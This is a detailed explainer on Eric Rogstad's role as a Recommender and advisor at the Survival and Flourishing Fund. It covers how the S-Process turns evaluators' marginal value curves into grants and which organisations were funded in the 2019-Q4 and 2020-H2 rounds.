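# Eric Rogstad as a Grant Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund

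## Who is Eric Rogstad, and in which rounds did Rogstad serve?

Eric Rogstad is a software engineer who has evaluated grant applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises donations to groups that work on the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and many of its grants go to research and policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. SFF has publicly named Rogstad as an evaluator in two grant rounds, in the last quarter of 2019 and the second half of 2020. He also helps run the fund, which is a separate role with different powers.

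### The fund and the people in a round

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises people to assess them, and donors then use the assessments to decide where to give. The main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. Tallinn publishes a list of philanthropic priorities to guide the assessors, but it isn't binding, and SFF notes that they sometimes support applications outside it.

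The fund began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. BERI had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded BERI, established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the procedure SFF uses to make its recommendations. SFF took over much of BERI's grant-making. It keeps money of its own at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that pays out grants on its advisers' recommendation. A sister organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the software and handles operations.

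A round is one cycle of applications, evaluation and recommendations. SFF names rounds by year and period, such as 2019-Q4 for the last quarter of 2019 and 2020-H2 for the second half of 2020. Recommenders evaluate the applications and estimate numerically how valuable it would be to fund each applicant. Funders are the donors whose money the round allocates, and they decide how far to defer to each Recommender. SFF's S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") computes suggested grants from the Recommenders' and Funders' numbers.

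A Recommender therefore has no budget. In both of Rogstad's rounds, the Funders could adjust the final amounts and make grants that the S-Process had not endorsed. The Funders were SFF itself and Tallinn, joined in 2020-H2 by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. From 2021 on, outside donors provided all the money for SFF's main rounds.

The fund was also much smaller then. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a total of $2.01 million for 2019-Q4. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in the 2026 Main Round.

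### Rogstad's background

Rogstad holds a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Duke University. According to his Survival and Flourishing Fund biography, he worked as an engineer at Amazon and Microsoft, co-founded the website Arbital, and was a founding engineer at EverMarkets, which the cryptocurrency firm CoinList later acquired. At CoinList, Rogstad led development of an exchange and derivatives platform that processed billions in trading volume.

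Most of this is commercial software work with no obvious bearing on philanthropy. The exception is Arbital, a platform for writing and sharing explanations together, which its makers built partly to improve reasoning about existential risk (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). So Rogstad had already worked on a project close to SFF's concerns, though as an engineer and founder. The biography lists no earlier job as a grant-maker or AI safety researcher. SFF published the Recommenders' names without their qualifications, so we can only guess why the organisers picked Rogstad.

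His career may since have turned towards research. In mid-November 2026, SFF's biography still said that Rogstad "will join" the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research, run by the AI developer Anthropic, that year. This could mean a late start, a change of plan or an outdated entry, so it is safest to treat the fellowship as an announced plan.

### The service record

Six people served as Recommenders in 2019-Q4, the earliest round that SFF lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) identifies the five who let SFF publish their names: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Critch, Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, and helped to build the S-Process.

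Two of the five named Recommenders had helped design the procedure, and one of them, Critch, had established SFF, which was providing part of the money. SFF did not state in the announcement who decided, on its behalf as a Funder, how much weight to give each Recommender.

Rogstad is named for the second time in the 2020-H2 round. That round also had six Recommenders, but this time only Habryka and Rogstad agreed to be public, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The table lists these two rounds alongside six later ones.

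| Round | Funders | Named Recommenders | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | Tallinn, SFF | Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, **Eric Rogstad**, Oliver Habryka | 1 |
| 2020-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | Oliver Habryka, **Eric Rogstad** | 4 |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn, McCaleb | Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Adam Marblestone | 2 |
| 2021-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, Casey and Family Foundation | Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz | 3 |
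| 2022-H2 | Tallinn | Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance, Scott Garrabrant | 3 |
| 2023-H1 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro, Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman | 6 |
| 2025 | Tallinn | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz | 3 |

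SFF tells applicants that its group of assessors changes regularly, and the lists of named Recommenders confirm this. Habryka is the only person from the first two lists who reappears in the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and he served again in the next round, according to the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) and the *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) each name three Recommenders, none of whom had appeared on the earlier lists.

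SFF then doubled the number of Recommenders to twelve, divided among three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom), in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It kept that arrangement in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Only five people appear more than once in the table: Habryka four times, Mowshowitz three times, and Rogstad, Solaiman and Watson twice each. Rogstad has therefore served in more rounds than most Recommenders have under their own names.

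It is unclear whether Rogstad served in the rounds missing from the table, which are 2020-H1, 2022-H1, 2023-H2, the 2026 Main Round and the smaller themed rounds that SFF has run since 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) announced that five Recommenders served in 2022-H1, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that six served in 2023-H2. The 2020-H1 round is of most interest because it falls between the two rounds in which Rogstad certainly served.

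### What anonymity hides

SFF publishes a Recommender's name only if that person agrees, so Rogstad served in at least two rounds. In the six later rounds in the table, unnamed people filled 20 of the 48 places, and the announcements do not rule out Rogstad for any of those 20.

There is some reason to doubt that he was among them. He let SFF print his name twice, the second time when four of the six Recommenders stayed anonymous, so he was evidently comfortable being public when most of the group was not. He would probably have agreed again. But people's reasons change, particularly if they take on other duties at the same fund, so this only makes it less likely that he was among them.

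The rules also affect how much anyone can learn about the two rounds in which Rogstad served. Each Recommender could share their own inputs, both first drafts and final versions, with anyone and in any form, but had to conceal the identity of colleagues who wanted anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. SFF accepted that this sharing might make it easier for outsiders to deduce other Recommenders' inputs. It asked people not to try, saying this would be disrespectful to volunteers who had given their time on condition of anonymity.

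Rogstad's numbers are therefore private by default, though he could publish them himself. For 2020-H2, SFF published the resulting amounts and named two of the six people whose numbers went into the process. Without Rogstad's numbers, an outsider can tell little about his judgments, because many different sets of individual judgments could have produced the same list of grants.

### Rogstad's part in running SFF

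In a podcast conversation titled *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, that a small board runs SFF. He named its members as Critch, "Ethan" and, in the transcript's spelling, "Eric Rockstead". The last name is almost certainly a mishearing of Rogstad, since SFF's home page has biographies of three people: Critch, Rogstad and Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of SFC.

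Habryka was criticising the board for being too opinionated about which grants it allows, so he may have overstated how much control it has. He is still a good source on who sits on the board, since he worked closely with SFF on the S-Process, and the home page supports his account.

SFF's page about its *Initiative Committee* gives Critch and Rogstad the more modest title of "SFF Advisors". This is compatible with Habryka's description. A virtual fund may have no board in the legal sense, and Habryka may have meant only that these three people make the management decisions. "Advisor" may also have a technical meaning here, because SFF has a donor-advised fund, which pays out on the recommendation of its advisors.

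It is unclear when Rogstad took on this role. Ashkie joined SFC as a product manager in 2023 and became chief executive later that year, so the board that Habryka described cannot have existed in that form before 2023. Rogstad's own involvement could be older, but there is no public evidence that he helped to manage SFF when he was scoring applications in 2019 and 2020. As a Recommender, he was one of six people stating what each application was worth, and the Funders could discount his view. Managers, by contrast, can set the conditions under which every Recommender works, including which grants the fund will permit.

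The advisory role includes a place in the discussions of the Initiative Committee, which SFF launched in 2024 to make grants alongside the S-Process. Committee members approach groups and individuals who they think could advance its priorities, rather than waiting for applications. They offer either a gift towards general running costs or a grant for a specific project that the committee proposes. Tallinn and Critch wrote the priorities, with comments from others whom SFF does not name.

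The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the committee hosts discussions between Tallinn, the advisers Critch and Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or disapprove a grant. The most natural reading is that only the anonymous members vote, so Rogstad would take part in the discussion but have no formal say in the decision. However, the wording does not rule out a vote for the advisers.

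Each member may have a lot of influence in a group of that size. S-Process evaluators review submitted applications, whereas in the committee someone has to suggest an organisation before anyone can vote on it, and Rogstad takes part in those discussions with the main donor. How often he has suggested an organisation is not public. SFF lists the Initiative Committee's grants on its home page alongside those from the S-Process, giving the recipient, amount and purpose of each but not who suggested it.

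## How does the S-Process turn a Recommender's judgments into grants?

Each Recommender in the S-Process states how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, rather than voting on grants or agreeing on a shared list. Software then simulates what would happen if the Funders let each Recommender direct part of the money. The Recommenders discuss their evaluations, change their numbers and run the simulation again.

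SFF published only a few sentences about the mechanics of Rogstad's two rounds, 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2, and gave fuller descriptions later. Only some of the steps are therefore certain for those rounds, and the rest are likely.

### Applications and first evaluations

A round opens with a call for applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) set a deadline of 5 September for a round expected to distribute between $2.5 million and $3 million that December. It referred applicants to Tallinn's list of priorities and to SFF's own, much broader aim of improving humanity's long-term prospects.

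Applicants then filled in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020). They named a base amount that they were fairly confident of using, attached a budget of a page or less, and said how sure they were of the plan, in percentages if possible. They could add an "ambitious" request for a larger total, with a less certain plan. They also had to state how much money they already had, whether a partial grant would be useful, and which other funders had turned them down. Recommenders needed this information because they had to judge how much difference each further sum would make, as well as how good the organisation was.

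The clearest picture of the evaluation stage comes from 2021-H2, when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a Recommender. Tallinn approached people he thought would do the job well, looking for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning Recommenders. He made the final selection partly at random. It is unclear whether he had chosen Rogstad's groups the same way.

The 2021-H2 Recommenders first looked through the applications and declared conflicts of interest. At their first meeting they voted on how to treat each conflict and worked out who wanted to investigate which organisations. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't fund it. This rule hurt the applicant less than it would have under a majority vote, since any other Recommender could still direct money to the applicant. Everyone then made a first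 pass through the list, giving numerical estimates of how much good various amounts of funding would do.

In 2020-H2, Rogstad probably didn't have to score every applicant. SFF told applicants they would receive numbers from each reviewer "who chooses to evaluate" their application.

### Marginal value functions

The numbers describe a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar to an organisation would do, given what it has already received. The curve normally slopes downwards, because an organisation funds its best plans first and weaker ones later.

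Recommenders entered these curves in a spreadsheet in both of Rogstad's rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund called them "marginal utility functions" in 2019-Q4 and "marginal value functions" in 2020-H2. By 2021-H1 it was referring to an app instead of a spreadsheet.

In 2021-H2, Mowshowitz and his colleagues shaped each curve with three settings. They chose the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would stop being useful, and the concavity, which is how far the curve bulges between those two points. With no bulge the curve is a straight line:

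*v(m) = v₀ × (1 − m/M)*

Here *m* is the money already granted, *v₀* is the value of the first dollar and *M* is the amount at which further money becomes useless. The value of the next dollar falls to half that of the first after $500,000 for an organisation that could use up to $1 million, and after $50,000 for one that could use only $100,000. So of two organisations with the same first-dollar value, the one that could use more money tends to get more. A concave curve stays high for longer and then drops steeply, which suits an organisation that needs to fill a fixed budget and has little use for more.

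Recommenders could also draw a curve for "hold", an imaginary applicant representing keeping the money for future rounds. This let them express the view that the remaining applicants weren't worth funding now.

Rogstad may well have used the same three settings, since SFF told applicants in 2020-H2 that each reviewer's evaluation would consist of "one to three numbers". But this is an inference, because SFF didn't explain on the form what the numbers measured.

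### The simulation

Once every Recommender has drawn a set of curves, the software combines them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the algorithm used in 2023-H2 cycled through the Recommenders, at each turn recommending money on behalf of one of them according to that person's curves. The Fund described the 2023-H1 process the same way, and the software was already taking turns between Recommenders in 2021-H2, in steps of $1,000.

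As a simplified example, suppose that two Recommenders, A and B, are evaluating three organisations, X, Y and Z. Let *m* be the amount, in thousands of dollars, that A or B has already granted to an organisation, and let no value fall below zero.

- A values the next dollar to X at 10 − *m*/20, to Y at 6 − *m*/50 and to Z at 0.
- B values the next dollar to X at 0, to Y at 4 − *m*/50 and to Z at 9 − *m*/25.

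A thinks X is excellent, B thinks Z is excellent, and both think Y is fairly good. They alternate, with A going first, and each places $50,000 three times.

| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next dollar to X | To Y | To Z | $50,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 6 | 0 | X |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 | 9 | Z |
| 3 | A | 7.5 | 6 | 0 | X |
| 4 | B | 0 | 4 | 7 | Z |
| 5 | A | 5 | 6 | 0 | Y |
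| 6 | B | 0 | 3 | 5 | Z |

X ends up with $100,000, Y with $50,000 and Z with $150,000. A turned to Y only after two grants had lowered the value of giving more to X. A's grant to Y also lowered B's value for Y from 4 to 3, because that value depends on Y's total funding, whoever directs it.

Suppose instead that the software averages the two sets of curves before it allocates anything. The first dollar to X is worth 5, halfway between A's 10 and B's 0. Y also starts at 5, and Z at 4.5. If the software places the same $300,000 in steps of $50,000, always where the average is highest, each organisation gets $100,000. Very small steps barely change the turn-taking result, but here they give Y about $116,000 and X and Z a little over $90,000 each.

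Averaging would count B's indifference against X and favour Y, which both find acceptable. With turn-taking, A can fund X without persuading B. This is why SFF says that the S-Process generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that its recommendations don't represent the group's average opinion.

Turn-taking also makes the scale of each person's numbers irrelevant. If A multiplied every value by ten, A's order of preference would stay the same, and so would the grants. Averaging, however, would shift the result toward A's preferences, giving X and Y $150,000 each and Z nothing.

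In 2024 SFF added a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. The Future Society, a think tank, got its entire $97,000 recommendation from this average, while MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, got $639,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the average. The Main Track recommendation may already have met most of MATS's needs, so the zero doesn't prove that the typical Recommender thought poorly of it. SFF kept the synthetic Recommender in 2025 and specified that it gave each person equal influence, so nobody could dominate it by using bigger numbers.

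It is less certain that turn-taking produced the grants in Rogstad's own rounds. SFF described the procedure in 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2 as favouring what one Recommender was excited about. Turn-taking would do this, but so would other algorithms. Lightspeed Grants, a related programme that Habryka's organisation ran in 2023, first worked out how each evaluator would spend their budget alone. Where several evaluators had funded the same dollars of a grant, it refunded part of the money to each to spend on their next choices, and repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. In the example, A alone would fund X and Y, and B alone would fund only Z. Nothing overlaps, so this method would give the same grants as turn-taking.

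### Discussion and revised inputs

The first simulation gives Recommenders results to debate. In 2021-H2, they used their second meeting for the discussions they had voted most valuable, and the software highlighted where their evaluations differed most. They then held an optional extra meeting and a final one, at the end of which the organisers locked the numbers. Between meetings, they read, spoke to applicants and each other, and revised their evaluations. As the deadline approached, they concentrated on changes that could plausibly alter a grant.

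By 2023, Recommenders were setting the agenda by approval voting. Each could vote for as many topics as they liked, and the most popular topics came first.

SFF confirmed that the Recommenders in 2020-H2 adjusted their curves through discussion during the round. It was less explicit about 2019-Q4, but its rules for that round mention "initial and final versions" of each Recommender's input documents, so Recommenders evidently could revise their numbers then too. Rogstad's final inputs would therefore have reflected what he learned from his colleagues. A reader would have to compare his first and last versions to see whether he changed his mind about an applicant.

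A Recommender can also affect grants by persuading others. In the example, B could persuade A to be less enthusiastic about X, and A would then move money elsewhere. Readers can't tell this kind of influence from the effect of B's own curves by looking at the published amounts.

### How the Funders defer and adjust

A and B alternate turns in the example because the Funders trust them equally. In 2019-Q4, the Funders could also give Recommenders different weights by setting marginal utility functions of their own. SFF described these in 2020-H2 as value functions "for deferring to each Recommender", and the Funders could adjust them during the round.

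Funders make similar curves for Recommenders. Each curve shows how valuable the Funder thinks it would be to let a particular Recommender direct the next dollar, given how much that person has already directed. A Funder who trusts a Recommender's judgment but doesn't want to depend on it entirely can start that Recommender's curve high and make it fall quickly.

The choice can greatly change how much each organization gets. If a Funder relied only on A to distribute the $300,000, in the same steps of $50,000, X and Y would each get $150,000. If the Funder relied only on B, Z would get $200,000 and Y $100,000. SFF calls these alternatives "counterfactual delegation scenarios", and the S-Process takes its name from simulating them.

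Habryka explained to Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that each Recommender in effect writes an order in which to fund organisations. The list has to be long enough to cover a wide range of budgets, because Recommenders don't know in advance how much money will flow through them or which of their favourites someone else will fund first. The Funder then decides the order in which Recommenders receive money and, at the end, how much to give in total. By moving a slider, the Funder can see which grants another million dollars would produce before committing to it.

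Habryka thinks it matters that the Funder moves last. A Recommender might give an organisation a low score, hoping that colleagues will fund it and leave more money for the Recommender's other favourites. A Funder who reads the reasoning can spot this and defer to that person less, or withdraw altogether. However, Habryka was describing the S-Process in general, and SFF didn't mention a slider in its short accounts of Rogstad's rounds.

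In 2021-H2, the largest amount directed by a Recommender was about twice the smallest, or three times the smallest including money held for later rounds. SFF didn't publish the Funders' weights in its announcements for 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2, so Rogstad could have had much more or less than a sixth of the influence.

The amounts SFF listed are what the Funders intended to give after any final adjustments, so they may differ from what the spreadsheet produced. SFF warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that it might add others later. Recommenders and Funders could also talk outside the procedure, so a Recommender could make a case directly to Tallinn.

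### The veto and the asterisks

In 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1, any Recommender could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant, even if the other five supported it. If one did, SFF left the grant off the published list.

The veto could block only SFF's endorsement of a grant, since Funders remained free to make unendorsed grants. For example, if five Recommenders admired an organisation and one thought it harmful, the objector could stop SFF from presenting the grant as the group's recommendation, but Tallinn could still read the arguments, side with the majority and make the grant.

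This leaves gaps in the lists from those years that are hard to fill. SFF promised to publish all of its own grants on its home page eventually, including any that a round hadn't endorsed, though it wouldn't label those as S-Process grants. It made no such promise about grants from Tallinn or McCaleb. An organisation could be missing from a list because nobody valued it enough, because someone vetoed it, or because SFF hadn't yet confirmed the details.

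The Survival and Flourishing Fund no longer mentioned a veto in its 2021-H2 announcement. In the next round, 2022-H1, the Fund marked a grant with one asterisk for each Recommender who wished to "disendorse" it publicly. This was milder than a veto because the grant stayed on the list. Readers could not see which Recommenders had objected.

Recommenders have rarely used asterisks. One appeared in 2022-H1, beside a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, which promotes legal rights for nature. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported none in 2022-H2, and there were none in either round of 2023. Two Recommenders disendorsed the Charter Cities Institute in 2024. In 2025, two objected to Ovelle Bio and one to Zig Zag Technology. Ovelle Bio still received a recommendation of $667,000, so an organization can get a large grant despite two public objections if other Recommenders are enthusiastic.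 Under the earlier rules, either objector could have kept Ovelle Bio off the list.

### What Recommenders may publish

SFF has kept the rule from Rogstad's rounds that Recommenders may publish their own inputs if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy.

On the 2020-H2 application form, applicants could choose separately whether to let reviewers reveal that they had applied, publish details of their basic request, publish numerical evaluations of them, or publish written evaluations. An organisation could let Rogstad publish his numbers about it, including how much he had recommended that it receive, without letting him publish his reasons. SFF told applicants that some reviewers might look more favourably on those who gave broader permission, because outsiders could then help to check the facts.

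## What was funded in Rogstad's rounds, and what can be traced to Rogstad?

SFF named Rogstad as a Recommender in two rounds, in which it published recommendations worth about $5.6 million for 32 organisations, nine of them recommended in both rounds. Rogstad's own evaluations don't appear to be public, so it is unclear which of these grants he wanted.

### The 2019-Q4 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2.01 million to 20 recipients in 2019-Q4. Tallinn's share was $1.09 million and SFF's was $920,000, and both contributed to nine of the grants.

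The Longevity Research Institute, which tested possible life-extending drugs in animals, got the most, at $300,000. Ought got $250,000 to study how to break hard questions into parts that people or machines can answer reliably. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, got $200,000, and Median Group, a small research group interested in global catastrophes, got $170,000. The Topos Institute, where mathematicians develop tools for modelling complex systems, got $150,000.

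Some of the other choices were further from SFF's usual concerns. OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness) received $100,000. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an essay that OAK supported, describes it as a monastic community in the Berkeley hills.

The announcement is the best source for this round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined list of grants from all its rounds omits all 15 of Tallinn's grants from 2019-Q4. The grants it does include for that round total $920,000, and six recipients, including Topos, are missing entirely. The combined list also includes six grants from 2019-Q3, worth $880,000. SFF's announcements page starts with 2019-Q4 and doesn't name the people who evaluated the earlier grants, so it is also unclear whether Rogstad was involved in those.

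### The 2020-H2 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed grants to 21 recipients for 2020-H2, totaling $3.605 million, but it reports a total of $3.625 million on its announcements page. The fund had said that the list contained "most" of the endorsed recommendations, so the missing $20,000 may be a grant that it never added.

Tallinn provided $2.705 million, SFF $650,000 and McCaleb $250,000. SFF and McCaleb had provided the same amounts in 2020-H1, so they were probably working to fixed budgets. Tallinn had provided $920,000 in that round, and the increase in his contribution accounts for all of the growth between the two.

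Two organisations received 37% of the money. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, which researches how to make AI systems reliably beneficial to people, got $779,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell directs it, according to a profile of him by the American AI policy group ARI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then did mostly mathematical research on controlling advanced AI, got $543,000.

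The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, got the third-largest amount, $370,000. Topos got $295,000. SFF described this grant as "conditional support" but did not state the condition. The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which gave early-career researchers time to explore long-term problems, got $248,000.

The table combines the Funders' contributions to each recipient. The last column is a classification made to compare the two rounds, and SFF did not use it.

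| Recipient | 2019-Q4 | 2020-H2 | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | $779,000 | Mainly AI |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | – | $543,000 | Mainly AI |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $200,000 | $254,000 | Other |
| Topos Institute | $150,000 | $295,000 | Other |
| Future of Life Institute | – | $370,000 | Partly AI |
| Longevity Research Institute | $300,000 | – | Other |
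| Median Group | $170,000 | $98,000 | Partly AI |
| Ought | $250,000 | – | Mainly AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Research Scholars Programme | – | $248,000 | Partly AI |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | – | $247,000 | Partly AI |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $30,000 | $209,000 | Partly AI |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $140,000 | – | Other |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | $125,000 | Partly AI |
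| Modeling Cooperation | $50,000 | $74,000 | Mainly AI |
| Charter Cities Institute | $60,000 | $58,000 | Other |
| 80,000 Hours | $110,000 | – | Partly AI |
| AI Impacts | $100,000 | – | Mainly AI |
| OAK | $100,000 | – | Other |
| The Future Society | $50,000 | $37,000 | Mainly AI |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | $80,000 | – | Partly AI |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $70,000 | – | Partly AI |
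| Rethink Priorities | – | $57,000 | Other |
| Jason Crawford / The Roots of Progress | $20,000 | $35,000 | Other |
| Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub | $50,000 | – | Other |
| AI, Ethics and Society conference | $30,000 | $20,000 | Mainly AI |
| The Center for Election Science | – | $44,000 | Other |
| RadicalxChange Foundation | – | $39,000 | Other |
| Generation Pledge | – | $37,000 | Other |
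| Earth Law Center | $30,000 | – | Other |
| Center for Applied Utilitarianism | – | $21,000 | Other |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | $20,000 | – | Other |
| Effective Thesis | – | $15,000 | Partly AI |
| **Total** | **$2,010,000** | **$3,605,000** | |

### How much went to work on AI?

"Mainly AI" covers organisations that worked mainly on AI safety, policy or forecasting at the time. "Partly AI" covers organisations that treated AI as one of several risks, and advisers who steered students and professionals towards work on those risks. BERI is listed as "Partly AI" because its support for existential-risk projects includes technical and administrative help for academics working on AI alignment, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

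By this count, the "mainly AI" group received $480,000 (24% of the money) in 2019-Q4 and $1.453 million (40%) in 2020-H2. Including the "partly AI" group, the share was 47% in 2019-Q4 and 77% in 2020-H2.

Some of the labels are debatable. Median Group had published on when advanced AI might arrive, and counting it as "mainly AI" would change the narrower shares to 32% and 43%, a much smaller increase. Nearly all the grants were for general support, which recipients can spend as they like. OAK, for example, counts as "other" but supported an essay about AI alignment research.

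The increase depends almost entirely on CHAI and MIRI, which received 91% of the "mainly AI" money in 2020-H2. Without their two grants, that group's share of the money would have been only 6%. Neither was on the 2019-Q4 list, and SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so it's unclear whether either applied. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that the Recommenders, let alone Rogstad in particular, had become more interested in AI.

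### What became of the recipients?

Topos has had the steadiest support. SFF's combined list and the two announcements show about $3.1 million in recommended grants to the institute between 2019 and 2026. SFF has also offered it $438,000 in matching pledges, which pay out only if the institute raises money elsewhere.

Ought received two more recommendations, of $542,000 in 2021-H2 and $358,000 in 2023-H1. It developed Elicit, an AI research assistant, and turned it into a separate company in 2023. SFF's list has no later grants to Ought.

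MIRI doesn't appear again as a direct recipient until 2024, when SFF recommended $54,000. A year later SFF offered it a matching pledge of $1.607 million, one of the largest sums in that round.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is still running, and its website lists a 2026 symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk. It also gave its name to a training programme for AI safety researchers, which is now the independent organisation MATS Research. SFF recommended $345,000 to the programme in 2023-H2.

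In 2020, Rethink Priorities was best known for its research on animal welfare. It has since moved toward AI, and now has an AI department alongside its animal welfare and global health departments. It also runs a fund that divides donations between causes.

The Longevity Research Institute, the biggest recipient of 2019-Q4, does not appear on SFF's list again. SFF was still supporting work on ageing in 2026, when it recommended $1.169 million for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation. Oxford closed another recipient, the Future of Humanity Institute, in 2024.

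None of this is strong evidence about the quality of the early grants. Most of these organisations had other donors, and an organisation can survive after a bad grant or close after a good one.

### Can any grant be traced to Rogstad?

Any Recommender could veto an endorsement, so Rogstad chose not to block any of the grants on the two lists. The lists show nothing else about his view of a particular recipient. He may have been its strongest supporter or thought it mediocre but harmless, and in 2020-H2 he may not have evaluated it at all.

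The published data is far too limited to reconstruct Rogstad's numbers. Each announcement has 29 rows, one for each combination of Funder and recipient. If all six Recommenders in 2020-H2 had evaluated all 21 listed recipients, using the one to three numbers that SFF mentioned to applicants, they would have entered between 126 and 378 numbers. Those totals exclude applicants who got nothing and the Funders' own curves.

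The grant sizes suggest a little more, but they are weak evidence because the Funders didn't have to weight the Recommenders equally and could adjust the amounts afterwards. If the six Recommenders directed equal shares, each would have controlled $335,000 in 2019-Q4, so one of them could have accounted for the Longevity Research Institute's entire $300,000. In 2020-H2 each would have controlled about $601,000, so at least two would have had to back CHAI for it to get $779,000. If exactly two did, and nothing else distinguished the six, there would be a one-in-three chance that Rogstad was one of them.

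Rogstad and Habryka are the only people known to have served in both the 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2 rounds. Nine recipients got money in both rounds, receiving 38% of the 2019-Q4 total and 30% of the 2020-H2 total. One could guess that these recipients were funded twice because the two men favoured them.

Topos fits this guess especially well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists two 2024 grants to Topos from its Initiative Committee, totaling $400,000. Rogstad takes part in that committee's discussions, but so do Tallinn and Critch. Tallinn helped to fund Topos in both of Rogstad's rounds, and Critch was a Recommender in the first. Topos also won recommendations in many rounds where SFF didn't name Rogstad. The pattern doesn't single him out, because several people could have liked Topos.

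Each Funder decided separately how far to trust each Recommender. In 2020-H2, 52% of Tallinn's money went to "mainly AI" organisations, compared with 6% of SFF's and none of McCaleb's. The Funders may have trusted different Recommenders, and they may also have divided the grants among themselves for practical reasons. A reader would need both the Funders' unpublished weights and some independent knowledge of Rogstad's tastes to learn anything about him from these figures.

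Rogstad's connections don't show which grants Rogstad influenced, because the field was small and many people who knew it well enough to judge applications had connections with the applicants. Arbital, which Rogstad co-founded, hosted much of the writing on AI alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, so Rogstad might well have wanted to fund MIRI. But Critch had similar connections, according to the biographies published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), having worked at CHAI and MIRI and co-founded CFAR and BERI. Those four received 51% of the 2020-H2 money, and SFF doesn't name Critch as a Recommender in that round.

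A connection between Rogstad and a grantee can also be evidence that he didn't direct money to it. Rogstad used to sit on BERI's board, and BERI received $247,000 in 2020-H2. If he was still a director then, and the round had the same conflict-of-interest rule as 2021-H2, he couldn't have directed any of that money to BERI.

Rogstad's own account would be the best evidence. He was free to publish his inputs, but there is no sign that he did so for either round. He also does not seem to have written a post or comment explaining why he favoured or opposed a particular applicant.

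Other Recommenders have been more forthcoming. Mowshowitz wrote at length about his first round, in 2021, and published a guide for other donors after his second. *The Big Nonprofits Post* says that in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could fund everything he thought worth funding, but that three years later there were more than twice as many applications and they were consistently better. There is no comparable account from Rogstad, so it isn't possible to say whether he found the 2019 applicants strong or weak.

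Some funds routinely attach names to individual grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, fund manager Adam Gleave signed the explanation of a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent AI alignment research. Shimi planned to collaborate with another fund manager, Evan Hubinger, who according to the report took no part in the vote or the final discussion. In its announcements for 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2, SFF did not name who made the case for any grant or who stayed out of the decision.

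## What do people who have worked in the process say for and against it?

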